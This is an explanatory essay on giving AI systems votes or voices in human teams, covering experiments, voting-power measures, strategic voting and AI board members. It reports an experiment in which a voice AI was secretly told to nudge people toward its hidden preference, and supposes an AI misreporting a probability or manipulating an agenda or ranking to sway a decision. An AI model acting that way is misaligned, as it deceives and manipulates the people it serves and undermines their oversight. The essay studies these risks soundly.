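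A single AI that was often wrong significantly worsened the team's results. A calculation with equal votes shows the same effect. If a doctor is right in 75% of cases, two AI systems are each right in 85%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right in 91% of cases. If one of the AI systems is right in only 55% of cases, the majority's accuracy falls to 82%, below the 85% of the better AI alone. Log-odds weights would prevent this loss by letting the better AI decide, but a team can calculate them only once it knows which AI is weak.

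### How AI voices change the conversation

An AI that talks a lot can reduce the attention people pay to each other. In a 2026 experiment, Nia Nixon and colleagues compared 16 teams of two undergraduates and an AI with 17 teams of three undergraduates (reviewed in Graffius, 2026, *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*). Each team spent 18 minutes discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text chat. The AI talked more than anyone else, but its messages contained the least new information. Students in the mixed teams responded less to one another and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status.

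Graffius points out that the mixed teams had two people and the other teams had three, which changes how people talk even without an AI. The AI was also a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a fixed personality. The experimenters didn't vary how much it talked, so the experiment can't show that its talkativeness caused the students' reactions. The experiment also lacked a strong measure of decision quality, and a team whose members feel less valued may still decide well.

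The number of AI members matters too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of 24 in which people and AI agents described the same abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the members worked in random pairs. Each wrote a description, then saw the partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Chen and colleagues measured agreement by the average similarity of the final descriptions, where 1 would mean that they were identical:

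| AI agents among the 24 members | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

With three agents, the group agreed more closely than people did on their own, and it settled on a description in the people's language, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With eight or twelve agents, people moved towards the agents' language more than the agents moved towards theirs, but the group didn't settle on a common description. With 18, the group agreed again, but on a description in the agents' language, with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in that group reported agreeing less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did.

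People were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to conformity, since people are drawn to a description close to what most of the group already uses, whoever wrote it.

The agents were influential because they resembled one another. They all ran on the same model, began with similar descriptions and changed them little. When Chen and colleagues instructed eight agents to keep more firmly to their own descriptions, agreement fell by another 10%. The ratio of the agents' influence on the final description's ideas to their influence on its wording more than doubled. When a weaker model with less consistent descriptions replaced the agents, agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

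Copies of a model can share a single vote, but when several copies voice the same view in a discussion, people may mistake the repetition for independent support. A team should therefore let copies of one model speak only once as a group, or at least tell people that they are copies.

The descriptions had no correct answer, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. Chen and colleagues used one family of models, and the group with the most agents included only six people. The exact shares at which agreement broke down and returned may well differ for other models and tasks.

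The design of the meeting also affects an AI's influence. Johnson and colleagues observed 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners who discussed plans for a fictional school with a voice AI called Lisa. The AI had a preference of its own, which the participants didn't know about, and instructions to nudge them towards it. Each pair tried three arrangements:

- In Roundtable mode, the AI sat at the virtual table and could speak at any time.
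- In Peripheral mode, it sat outside the circle and could raise a hand, but someone had to invite it in.
- In Breakout mode, each person consulted it alone in a separate room.

Out of politeness, people in the group often invited the AI to speak, which gave it more chances to promote its preference. They also questioned its claims together. One participant noticed that the AI kept taking her side, so she started supporting her partner's ideas to restore the balance. But people challenged the AI less bluntly than they would have in private, because someone else was watching.

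Participants mostly didn't notice the AI's influence in the separate rooms. The AI praised people's ideas and worked its own preference into them. One pair had agreed on a course about cultural experiences, but both came back from their rooms talking about trade. Some participants also asked the AI for arguments that would demolish their partner's position.

Peripheral mode was the most popular, but most pairs invited the AI in early and then left it in the discussion. A button to dismiss the AI therefore gives people less control than it seems to. The tasks had no correct answers, so Johnson and colleagues could not tell which arrangement led to better decisions. Consulting the AI in private also doesn't keep people's opinions independent, because they all hear from the same adviser.

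### Discussion compared with voting

Most of these experiments don't show what would have happened if the team had simply voted. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison possible. It studies debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right.

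The debates concerned little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements, only one of which was true. Across five experiments, 507 people judged which statement was true before and after reading the arguments. Some then discussed the question for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator. Others discussed it with two AI models, each told to defend one of the statements.

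| Procedure | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals in human groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Individuals with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |

People learned from the arguments but gained nothing measurable from the discussion that followed. Those who talked with the two AI models improved slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. One of those models always defended the false statement, so we can infer little from these results about an AI member that tries to find the right answer.

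Carro and colleagues calculated the votes afterwards from answers people had given individually. The gains from voting look large partly because those groups started from lower accuracy. After the debate, individuals in the same data were right about 61% of the time. A majority vote raised this by only about one percentage point, and weighting votes by confidence raised it by about four. Confidence was informative, since answers given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, although these made up only 28% of all answers.

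Carro and colleagues also ran discussions among AI models alone, which show how an AI member might react to a majority. They instructed some models to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a model in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a model in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way 54% of the time. Requiring consensus also reduced the share of correct panel decisions from 49% to 44%.

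Models in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (26%) than a wrong one (18%). In panels of different models, the pattern was reversed, clearly so in panels of seven, where discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The false beliefs were artificial, so these rates may not apply to ordinary disagreements. Still, an AI that can follow a discussion can also be swayed by it, unlike the rigid essay-scoring AI of 2023. For example, if two doctors talk a model out of a correct diagnosis, its final vote repeats their mistake.

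### One person with an AI or a group with an AI

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, compared individuals and groups in the assistant structure. Master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with an AI, either individually or in groups of four. The AI was simulated with prepared answers, 13 of which were right. Some groups discussed each puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw the answer first.

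| Arrangement | Before discussion and advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 68.4% |
| One person with the AI | – | 69.1% |
| Group that discussed first | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Group that saw the AI's answer first | 57.9% | 78.9% |

For the groups, the middle column shows the result of a vote weighted by the members' confidence. One person with the AI did about as well as the AI alone, in line with the experiments on single advised users. Both kinds of group did better than the AI, but neither difference was statistically significant. The AI's wrong answers misled groups less often than they misled individuals.

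The groups that discussed first answered at three points. Across their puzzles, a weighted vote before any discussion would have produced 38 errors. The groups made 32 errors after one minute of discussion, and 19 after seeing the AI's answer and talking for another minute. Errors fell by 6 with the first discussion and by 13 after the AI's answer arrived, which doesn't support Natali and colleagues' conclusion that deliberation with peers boosts performance most.

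The comparison between the two orders is also uncertain. Groups that saw the AI's answer first had two minutes to discuss it, while the others had one, and the sample was tiny. The paper mentions six groups, but its statistics imply seven.

A group of four uses four times as much human labour as one person, for a gain of 6 to 10 percentage points over one person with an AI. Four people who each consulted the AI and then voted without talking would use the same labour, but Natali and colleagues did not test that arrangement. Their results therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from discussion and how much from having more people.

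### An AI facilitator without a vote

An organisation might try to limit an AI's influence by letting it run the discussion without a vote. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues tested this with 879 people who divided $7,200 of real money among charities. In each round, each member of a three-person group split a budget among three charities, discussed it with the others by text chat for five minutes, and then split it again. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the actual donations.

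The larger of two studies compared 225 groups in three conditions. In the first, an AI summarised the discussion. In the second, an AI checked the discussion against a list of common problems, such as agreeing too early, and asked questions when it detected one. The third had no facilitator. Neither AI significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, because groups had an incentive to agree and typically scored about 91 out of 100 after their first discussion.

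However, the AI changed where some of the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues looked for such shifts in an exploratory analysis across nine charities and two facilitators. But each shift had a probability below 0.1% of arising by chance, so neither is likely to be a fluke.

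The transcripts suggest that the AI shifted the budget by often repeating splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, which made them look like serious options or starting points for negotiation. The AI could affect the result this way without being given a preference. Because no split was objectively correct, the experiment can't show that the AI made the decisions worse, but it does show that the AI wasn't a neutral facilitator.

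Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but their messages were no more evenly distributed than without one. In the smaller study, which compared three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. Participants preferred Gemini and the equally wordy GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much. An organisation that chose its facilitator by user satisfaction could therefore end up with one that dominates the conversation.

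Removing an AI's vote thus doesn't remove its influence on the outcome, which is one reason formal measures of voting power are incomplete. One remedy is to have ordinary software display every member's first proposal side by side, so the group doesn't depend on what the AI chooses to repeat.

### When to vote and when to show the AI's view

A team should collect votes before discussion whenever the question has a correct answer, even if it plans to vote again later. Only the first votes are independent of the conversation, and they show how strong the evidence is. Suppose two doctors, each 75% accurate, vote "cancer" and an AI that is 85% accurate votes "harmless". The probability of cancer is 61%. If the AI then changes its answer to agree with the doctors, applying the log-odds weights to the final votes would give odds of 3 × 3 × 5.67 = 51, or a probability of 98%. Without new evidence,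 the probability is still 61%, and the patient may need another test.

Whether a team should discuss a case depends on what its members know. If two doctors and an AI have all examined the same image and nothing else, they have few facts to exchange, and counting their first votes is quick and avoids conformity. But if one doctor has spoken to the patient and another knows the family history, the first votes can be unanimous and wrong because each member lacks facts that another has. Discussion can also reveal that members have understood the question differently. When the question is about goals, such as how to divide a charity budget, discussion lets people explain what they value.

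The AI's verdict should usually stay hidden until people have recorded their own, as Choudhary and colleagues advise. However, the experiments on discussion have not shown that this makes the final decision more accurate, and in Natali's experiment the groups that saw the AI's answer first did slightly better. Unlike its verdict, relevant facts from the AI should be shared before people vote. If the AI detects a drug interaction that the doctors have overlooked, hiding it only makes their votes less informed.

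These considerations suggest a procedure similar to the one Zheng and colleagues used, except that members exchange facts before they reveal their answers:

1. Every member, including the AI, separately records an answer, a confidence level and the main facts behind it.
2. The members pool their facts, and someone lists them where everyone can see them.
3. The members reveal their answers and discuss the disagreements.
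4. Each member votes again in private, without having to reach a consensus, and a fixed rule combines the votes.

A team can also start a new session of the same model, give it the list of facts without anyone's verdict, and have it vote again. This second vote reflects what the discussion uncovered without pressure from the majority. Human members can't vote this way because they can't forget their colleagues' opinions. The choice of facts can still be one-sided, so the list should include facts that count against the majority's answer.

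No experiment has tested this exact procedure, and it takes longer than a simple vote. A hospital can check whether the extra time is worthwhile by recording the votes before and after discussion. Once it knows the correct answers, it can count how many wrong decisions the discussion corrected and how many correct decisions it made wrong. If the second number is larger, the hospital should use the votes from before the discussion.

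## Voting power and conflicting goals

A member's voting weight doesn't show how much influence that member has. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) gives an example from the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. The other five countries each had an even number of votes, so their votes could never add up to exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome.

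### Measuring voting power

The Banzhaf measure of voting power counts how often a member's vote could change the result. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace it to the geneticist Lionel Penrose, who published the idea in 1946. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work. In the notation of *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), the power of member i is

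bᵢ = |Bᵢ| / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Here n is the number of members, 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of ways the others can vote yes or no, and |Bᵢ| is the number of those ways in which member i's vote decides the outcome.

Suppose a team has two doctors, each with a log-odds weight of 1.10, and an AI that is 85% accurate and has a weight of 1.73. Any two members together have more than half the total weight, so a member's vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. The other two can vote in four ways and disagree in two of them, so every member has a power of 0.5, just as with equal votes. If the AI's weight rises to 2.94, it exceeds the doctors' combined 2.20. The AI then has a power of 1 and the doctors have none.

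Adding a doctor can make the AI more powerful. With a weight of 2.94, the AI has a power of 0.75 in a team with three doctors and 0.875 in a team with four. In both teams, it loses only if every doctor votes against it, and four doctors are less likely to agree than three. With five doctors, four can outvote the AI and the fifth, so the AI's power drops to 0.625. Luxembourg similarly gained power in 1973, 1981 and 1995 as new countries joined.

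A member without power is still on the winning side half the time. If r is the share of vote patterns in which a member's side wins, the member's power is 2r − 1. A hospital therefore can't conclude that a doctor has influence just because most decisions go her way.

The measure treats every pattern of votes as equally likely. This is useful for judging a rule before anyone has used it, but in real votes some patterns are more common than others. With equal votes in the medical example, the AI's vote is decisive in 300 of the 800 cases and each doctor's in 260. If the doctors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the doctors disagree on only 150 cases, and the AI's vote is decisive only in those. The measure also covers only votes, so an AI facilitator without a vote has a power of 0 even though it can steer the discussion.

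### Vetoes, quotas and blocs

A quota is the total weight an answer needs to win. The next table shows how quotas and blocs change the power of each side. The second, third and fourth rows use weights of 2.94 for the AI and 1.10 for each doctor.

| Team and rule | Votes that are enough for "cancer" | AI's power | Each doctor's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doctors and an AI, equal votes | Any two members | 0.50 | 0.50 |
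| Two doctors and an AI, more than half the weight | The AI alone | 1 | 0 |
| Two doctors and an AI, quota of 3.5 | The AI and one doctor | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Two doctors and an AI, quota of 4.5 | All three members | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Four doctors and three AI seats that always agree, equal votes | The AI seats and one doctor, or all four doctors | 0.875 | 0.125 |

With a quota of 3.5, the AI has a veto over "cancer", because the doctors can't reach the quota without it. With a quota of 4.5, every member has a veto. These vetoes can block "cancer" but not "harmless", so they could leave a patient untreated. A hospital that gives anyone a veto should therefore check which answer becomes the default.

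A tie-breaking vote does not necessarily give the AI more power than the other voters. If four doctors vote and the AI votes only when they split two against two, the result is always the same as if all five voted with equal weight. Each of the five has a voting power of 0.375 under both rules.

In the last row, the AI seats have three of the seven votes but most of the power, because they vote together and win unless all four doctors oppose them. If the seats voted independently, every member would have a power of about 0.31. The extra power from voting together is another reason to give copies of a model a single shared vote.

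Felsenthal and Machover explain that the Shapley–Shubik index, from 1954, treats power as a member's expected share of a fixed prize, such as posts in a coalition government. It gives each of three equal members one third, whether the rule is a majority or unanimity. The Banzhaf measure gives each of them 0.5 under majority rule and 0.25 under unanimity. It is more informative for a diagnosis because the members have no prize to divide.

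### When members want different things

Log-odds weights depend on how often members are right, so they only work for questions that have a correct answer. Suppose two doctors and an AI have to divide a hospital's budget between a new scanner and more nurses. The AI's 85% accuracy on moles doesn't determine how much earlier diagnosis should count against better daily care. The hospital also can't use agreement with past budget decisions as a substitute for accuracy, because that would give the most weight to whoever already sided with the majority.

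Differences in stakes can also justify unequal weights. A member's stake is the difference in benefit between the outcome that member prefers and the alternative. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes a result that weights should be proportional to stakes if the aim is the greatest total benefit. If one person would gain 5 from the scanner and two others would gain 2 each from the nurses, the first person should outvote the other two. An AI that has no interests of its own and represents nobody has no stake, so its weight would be 0. But stakes are hard to measure, and people have a reason to exaggerate them.

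Majority rule with equal votes needs neither accuracies nor stakes. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: swapping votes between members doesn't change the result.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
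- Positive responsiveness: extra support never hurts an option, and one changed vote is enough to break a tie.

List says that weighted majorities with unequal weights violate anonymity. But he also defines a rule by its results, so that two procedures that always produce the same outcomes count as the same rule. By that definition, weights of 1.73, 1.10 and 1.10 are majority rule. Anonymity fails only when the weights change outcomes, as they do when the first weight is 2.94. A quota that favours one option violates neutrality, though List notes that this can be justified, for example by the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial.

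May's theorem assumes a fixed list of voters and doesn't determine who belongs on it. Among people, equal treatment usually rests on the idea that everyone's interests count equally. That idea doesn't automatically extend to software, which an organisation can copy. If every copy counted as a voter, whoever could afford the most copies would win, even under an anonymous rule.

### Whether an AI should vote on values

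One argument for giving an AI a vote on goals is that it could represent people who aren't in the room. In the budget decision, the hospital could instruct it to argue and vote on behalf of future patients, whom the doctors may overlook. An AI could also apply the hospital's stated priorities consistently, which a tired committee might not do. And if some AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, excluding them would ignore their stake in some decisions.

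The main argument against giving an AI a vote is that it is unclear whose interests the vote serves. The AI's preferences may come from the company that trained it, the manager who wrote its instructions or the texts it learned from. Suppose a committee has a manager, three doctors and an AI, all with equal votes. If the AI is independent, each member has a voting power of 0.375. If it follows priorities that the manager wrote, the manager in effect has two votes. The manager and the AI then form a bloc with a power of 0.75, and each doctor's power falls to 0.25.

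The argument about future patients supports representing them, but a person could do this, and the AI may represent them badly. An AI can also present their case without voting. If an organisation still wants to give it a vote on goals, it should name the people the AI represents and let them, or someone accountable to them, approve the AI's instructions. The case for a vote based on the AI's own interests is weaker at present, because there is no agreed way to establish what those interests are.

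### How a rule combines different goals

*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* offers a way to calculate how members with different utility functions behave as a group. It has three steps:

1. Convert each member's utility u for a project into a probability of approving it, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Members approve projects they value highly almost every time, but make mistakes on borderline ones.
2. Combine the probabilities by the group's rule. If both of two members must approve, multiply their probabilities.
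3. Find the utility function that would make a single person approve projects at the same rates.

If both members must approve, the group's utility is close to the lowest of three numbers: the first member's utility, the second member's utility and the sum of the two. If one approval is enough, it is close to the highest of the three.

In one of the paper's examples, a project's value is x and the two members have utilities of 5 + x and −5 + 3x. The group can take a bet that wins 10 or loses 10. By its derived utility function, a group that needs both approvals would accept only if the chance of winning were at least 73%, while a group that needs one approval would accept at 11%. Alone, the members would accept at 25% and 58%, so each group looks more extreme than either member. But these figures assume that the group evaluates the bet like a single person with the derived utility function.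 If the members voted on the bet itself, the threshold would be close to 58% when both approvals are needed and 25% when one is.

Voting rules also affect decisions when members have opposing goals. In the paper's example, one group in a university department prefers theoretical researchers and the other prefers empirical ones. If both groups must approve, only candidates near the middle have much chance, and even the most acceptable one wins approval only about 20% of the time. If preferences stay the same but one group's approval is enough, the formula gives every candidate at least a 63% chance, and those at the extremes are almost certain to succeed.

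The paper proposes applying this method to AI members but doesn't model one. An AI could act as a gatekeeper, whose approval every project needs, or as a spotter, whose approval is enough. A cautious AI would block many projects as a gatekeeper but do little harm as a spotter, because people could still approve what it rejected. An AI that favours risky projects would be more dangerous as a spotter. The paper therefore advises firms to choose an AI's goals and its role together, and to work out its goals from its behaviour rather than assume that it is neutral. For example, a firm could show the AI pairs of projects that differ only in risk and record which ones it approves.

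### Strategic voting

Members may vote against their own judgement even if they all want the correct answer. As List explains, a vote matters only when it is decisive, and a voter can infer something about the others' votes from that. Suppose half of all moles are cancerous, and a team of two doctors, each 75% accurate, and an 85% accurate AI answers "cancer" only if all three vote for it. One doctor thinks a mole is harmless. Her vote matters only if the other two have voted "cancer". If they voted honestly, the odds of cancer are 3 × 5.67 / 3 = 5.67, a probability of 85%, even after counting her own reading. She should therefore vote "cancer". If everyone reasons like this, the votes no longer show what the members saw. Under majority rule, she would have no reason to misreport her reading.

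When goals differ, members can also exaggerate to offset someone else's weight. Suppose a hospital sets its number of emergency beds by averaging two proposals. A doctor wants 20 beds and the AI proposes 30. If she proposes 20, the average is 25. If she expects the AI to propose 30, she can propose 10 and get the 20 she wants. If the hospital doubles the AI's weight, she can propose 0 and still get 20, so the extra weight changes only how much she exaggerates.

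The median is harder to manipulate. If a second doctor proposes 24 beds and the other proposals are 20 and 30, the median is 24, and the first doctor can't lower it by proposing 10 or 0 instead of 20. The same holds for any odd number of members, as long as each prefers figures closer to their own ideal.

Control of the agenda can matter more than a vote. Suppose three members rank three uses of the budget:

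| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Scanner | Nurses | Beds |
| Doctor B | Nurses | Beds | Scanner |
| AI | Beds | Scanner | Nurses |

Suppose a majority of the committee prefers the scanner to nurses, another majority prefers nurses to beds, and a third prefers beds to the scanner. This pattern, which List calls a cycle, is the basis of Condorcet's paradox. If the committee votes on two options and then compares the winner with the third, the option left until last always wins. An AI that prepares the agenda can therefore get beds chosen by putting the scanner against nurses first, even though it has the same voting power as each doctor. Drawing the order at random removes this advantage, but whoever writes the list of options can still leave one out.

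The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that let members rank the options in any order, pick one winner from those rankings and have at least three possible winners. Under any such rule, either the same member always gets their favourite among the possible winners, or some member can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking, which is known as strategic voting.

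An AI can change the result of a Borda count by moving one option down its ranking. With four options, the Borda count gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Suppose two doctors both rank the options scanner, nurses, beds, software, and the AI ranks them nurses, scanner, beds, software. The scanner wins with 8 points to 7 for nurses. If the AI moves the scanner to last place, nurses win with 7 points to 6, although both doctors prefer the scanner.

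The theorem doesn't imply that voting is pointless or that members will usually manipulate it, since a member may not know the others' rankings well enough to benefit. It also doesn't apply to majority votes between two options, where members who care only about the outcome always do best by voting for the option they prefer. Nor does it apply to the median when members can have only certain kinds of preferences. The cancer example is a separate problem, because the doctor and her colleagues all want the same outcome.

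### Rewarding honest confidence

Weighting votes by confidence gives members a reason to overstate how sure they are. A doctor who is 75% sure has a weight of 1.10, but if she claims to be 99% sure, her weight rises to 4.60. An AI can also learn to overstate its confidence, without any intention to deceive, if its training rewards it for getting its answers adopted.

A proper scoring rule gives members their best expected score when they state their true confidence. The best known is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If a member gives an event a probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Suppose the doctor believes that a mole has a 75% chance of being cancerous:

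| Stated probability | Penalty if cancerous | Penalty if harmless | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.2451 |

She minimises her expected penalty by reporting honestly. If p is her true belief and q is the probability she states, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and the second term is zero only when q equals p. The squaring matters because if the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, she would do best by claiming 100% whenever her true belief was above 50%.

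The score encourages honesty only if members care more about their score than about winning the vote. Claiming 99% worsens the doctor's score by 0.0576 points on average, and she may accept that to get the treatment she favours. For an AI, the score has an effect only if developers use it in training or the hospital uses it to choose between models. The Brier score compares a forecast with an outcome, so it can't reward honesty about goals.

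### Splitting facts from goals

One way to keep an AI's values out of a decision is to let it vote on facts and let only people vote on goals. Suppose a hospital will fund a new operation only if it lengthens patients' lives, which is a question of fact, and if longer lives would be worth the cost, which is a question of goals. Two doctors and an AI hold these views:

| Member | Does it lengthen lives? | Would that be worth the cost? | Fund it? |
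|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor B | No | Yes | No |
| AI | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent but the majority's are not, which is known as the doctrinal paradox. The committee funds the operation if it votes on the two separate questions, but not if it votes on funding directly.

Splitting the question avoids the contradiction because nobody votes on funding. All three members vote on the factual claim, which passes two to one, and both doctors say longer lives would be worth the cost. The hospital therefore funds the operation, although two of the three members oppose it. That is defensible because the AI opposes it only on cost, and the hospital had decided not to count the AI's view on cost.

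Dietrich and List (2008) prove in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* that if the questions on an agenda are logically connected, no rule can do all of the following: accept every consistent set of opinions, give two members or groups the final say on different questions, produce consistent decisions, and always respect unanimous opinions. In their example, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half answers yes to its own question and no to the other's. Together, the experts' answers imply global warming, but every member rejects that conclusion.

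The same can happen at the hospital if the AI alone decides the facts. Suppose the AI believes that the operation lengthens lives but that longer lives aren't worth the cost, while both doctors believe that longer lives would be worth the cost but that the operation doesn't lengthen them. Combining the AI's answer on the fact with the doctors' answer on the goal commits the hospital to an operation that all three oppose. If the doctors also vote on the fact, they outvote the AI and the hospital doesn't operate.

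That remedy doesn't always work in larger teams. Suppose a team has three doctors and two AI systems. Two doctors doubt that the operation lengthens lives but think longer lives would be worth the cost. The third doctor and both AI systems believe that it works but costs too much. The team votes three to two that the operation works, the doctors vote two to one that longer lives would be worth the cost, and the hospital funds an operation that all five members oppose.

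Dietrich and List show that the conflict disappears if at least one member adopts the judgements of those who have the final say on the other questions. For example, if the doctors accepted the AI's answer on the factual question, they would support the operation, and there would be no unanimous opposition. Whether they should accept it depends on how accurate they and the AI are. Under the log-odds weights, two doctors who both disagree with the AI should trust their own view if the AI is 85% accurate, but defer to it if it is 95% accurate.

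The split also requires separate questions. "Is the risk acceptable?" combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how much risk to take. The hospital can instead ask the whole team for a probability and ask only the doctors how high it must be. This makes the value judgement visible, but members who know the threshold can still influence the decision by misreporting their estimates. Suppose the doctors require an 80% probability that the operation lengthens lives. An AI that estimates 85% but has instructions to favour cheap treatments could report 79% and block the funding. Its expected Brier penalty would rise by only 0.0036, which would barely discourage misreporting.

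The hospital should therefore collect the probabilities and the threshold separately, before anyone has seen both. It should also check whether past estimates were biased towards one decision, for example because operations worked more often than the AI predicted. If every member objects to the result, the committee should review its answers about both the facts and the goals before it acts.

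## Responsibility, the law and AI systems with board votes

If a human-AI team misses a patient's cancer, the patient may want an explanation and compensation. A court can order a doctor to pay damages, and a hospital can dismiss the doctor. Neither penalty works on an AI system, because it has no money or career to lose. The hospital can only switch it off, and the patient has to look for a person or company to sue.

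The assistant structure makes it clear who decided, but that person may have had little influence. In the medical example, a doctor who always follows the 85% accurate AI makes 120 mistakes in 800 cases, including 90 where her own reading was right. She is formally responsible for all 120, although her approval never changed an outcome. If colleagues blame her less for following the AI when it is wrong than for overruling it when it is right, she is also safer following it even when she has good reasons to disagree.

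A round table spreads the decision over several members. With equal votes, two doctors and the AI make about 95 mistakes in 800 cases. The AI can't win a vote alone, so every wrong decision had the support of at least one doctor. But in 45 of the 95 cases, the AI and one doctor outvoted a doctor who was right, and it would be unfair to blame that doctor for the result.

When votes have unequal weights, a decision can pass without any human support. An AI that is 95% accurate, with its vote weighted by the log-odds of its accuracy, decides every case and makes 40 mistakes. Both doctors voted against about 22 of these mistaken decisions. Responsibility then lies mainly with whoever chose the weights, so a hospital that uses a round table should name a person who answers for the voting rule and can suspend it.

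### How people divide the blame

People might be expected to blame the AI when something goes wrong. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that they blame the human more if the teammate is an AI than if it is another person. In four studies with 1,801 participants in total, people considered a two-member bank team that made a mistake in processing loans. One member was a person, and the other was either a second person or an AI. The descriptions gave no reason to blame one member more than the other. Participants rated the person's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, either imagining themselves in that role or judging someone else:

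| Study | Mistake | Person judged | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discrimination | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | Falsification and irresponsible lending | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | Filing error | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Irresponsible lending | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |

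The differences range from 7 to 14 points. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute them to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI worked within limits that others had set, so they saw the person as the one with a real choice. Neither participants' views of the AI's mental abilities nor a threat to their self-worth explained the effect.

The mistakes were imaginary and nobody faced a penalty. People who could lose their jobs may defend themselves more vigorously. All four studies concerned bank loans, and the researchers did not publish their analysis plans in advance. Still, the descriptions presented the AI as a teammate rather than a tool, which suggests giving an AI a more equal role doesn't necessarily shift blame onto it.

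### AI systems in the boardroom

Companies have announced AI members of their leadership since 2014. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, was the first to appoint one to its board, according to the news agency Fergana. Its program, VITAL, assessed investments in the life sciences. VITAL was not legally a director, and the firm treated it as an observer. But the firm said it would not invest without a positive assessment from VITAL. That promise amounted to a veto, which can be more powerful than a vote, although the human directors could abandon the promise.

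In 2016 the Finnish IT company Tieto gave an AI called Alicia T. a place on the management team of a new business unit, and announced that the AI could vote. A unit's management team is not a board of directors, so the rules on who can be a director didn't apply.

Other boards use AI without giving it a vote. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, created a board observer post for Aiden Insight, an AI that follows discussions and offers analysis and proposals. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that the British bank Lloyds uses an AI agent to prepare for meetings. A recruiter of directors told Birchall he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but called this "very uncommon".

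### What SKAI has done

On 26 September 2025, Kazakhstan's government elected an AI called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The government is the only shareholder of the fund, which owns stakes in the country's largest oil, mining, energy and transport companies. In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund announced SKAI on 2 October as a digital independent member with voting rights. SKAI is based on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008.

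SKAI attended its first meeting on 17 October. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge. An assistant without a vote could have given this report, and the fund's account of the meeting describes no vote. The evidence that SKAI voted is a statement by the fund's chief executive, reported by Birchall, that it "voted on all the items".

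Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report, lists SKAI as attending six of seven meetings in 2025. The board met in person five times that year, so SKAI must have taken part in at least one absentee meeting, where members vote by ballot without gathering. The attendance figures don't show how SKAI voted, whether it ever disagreed with the other members or whether its vote changed a decision.

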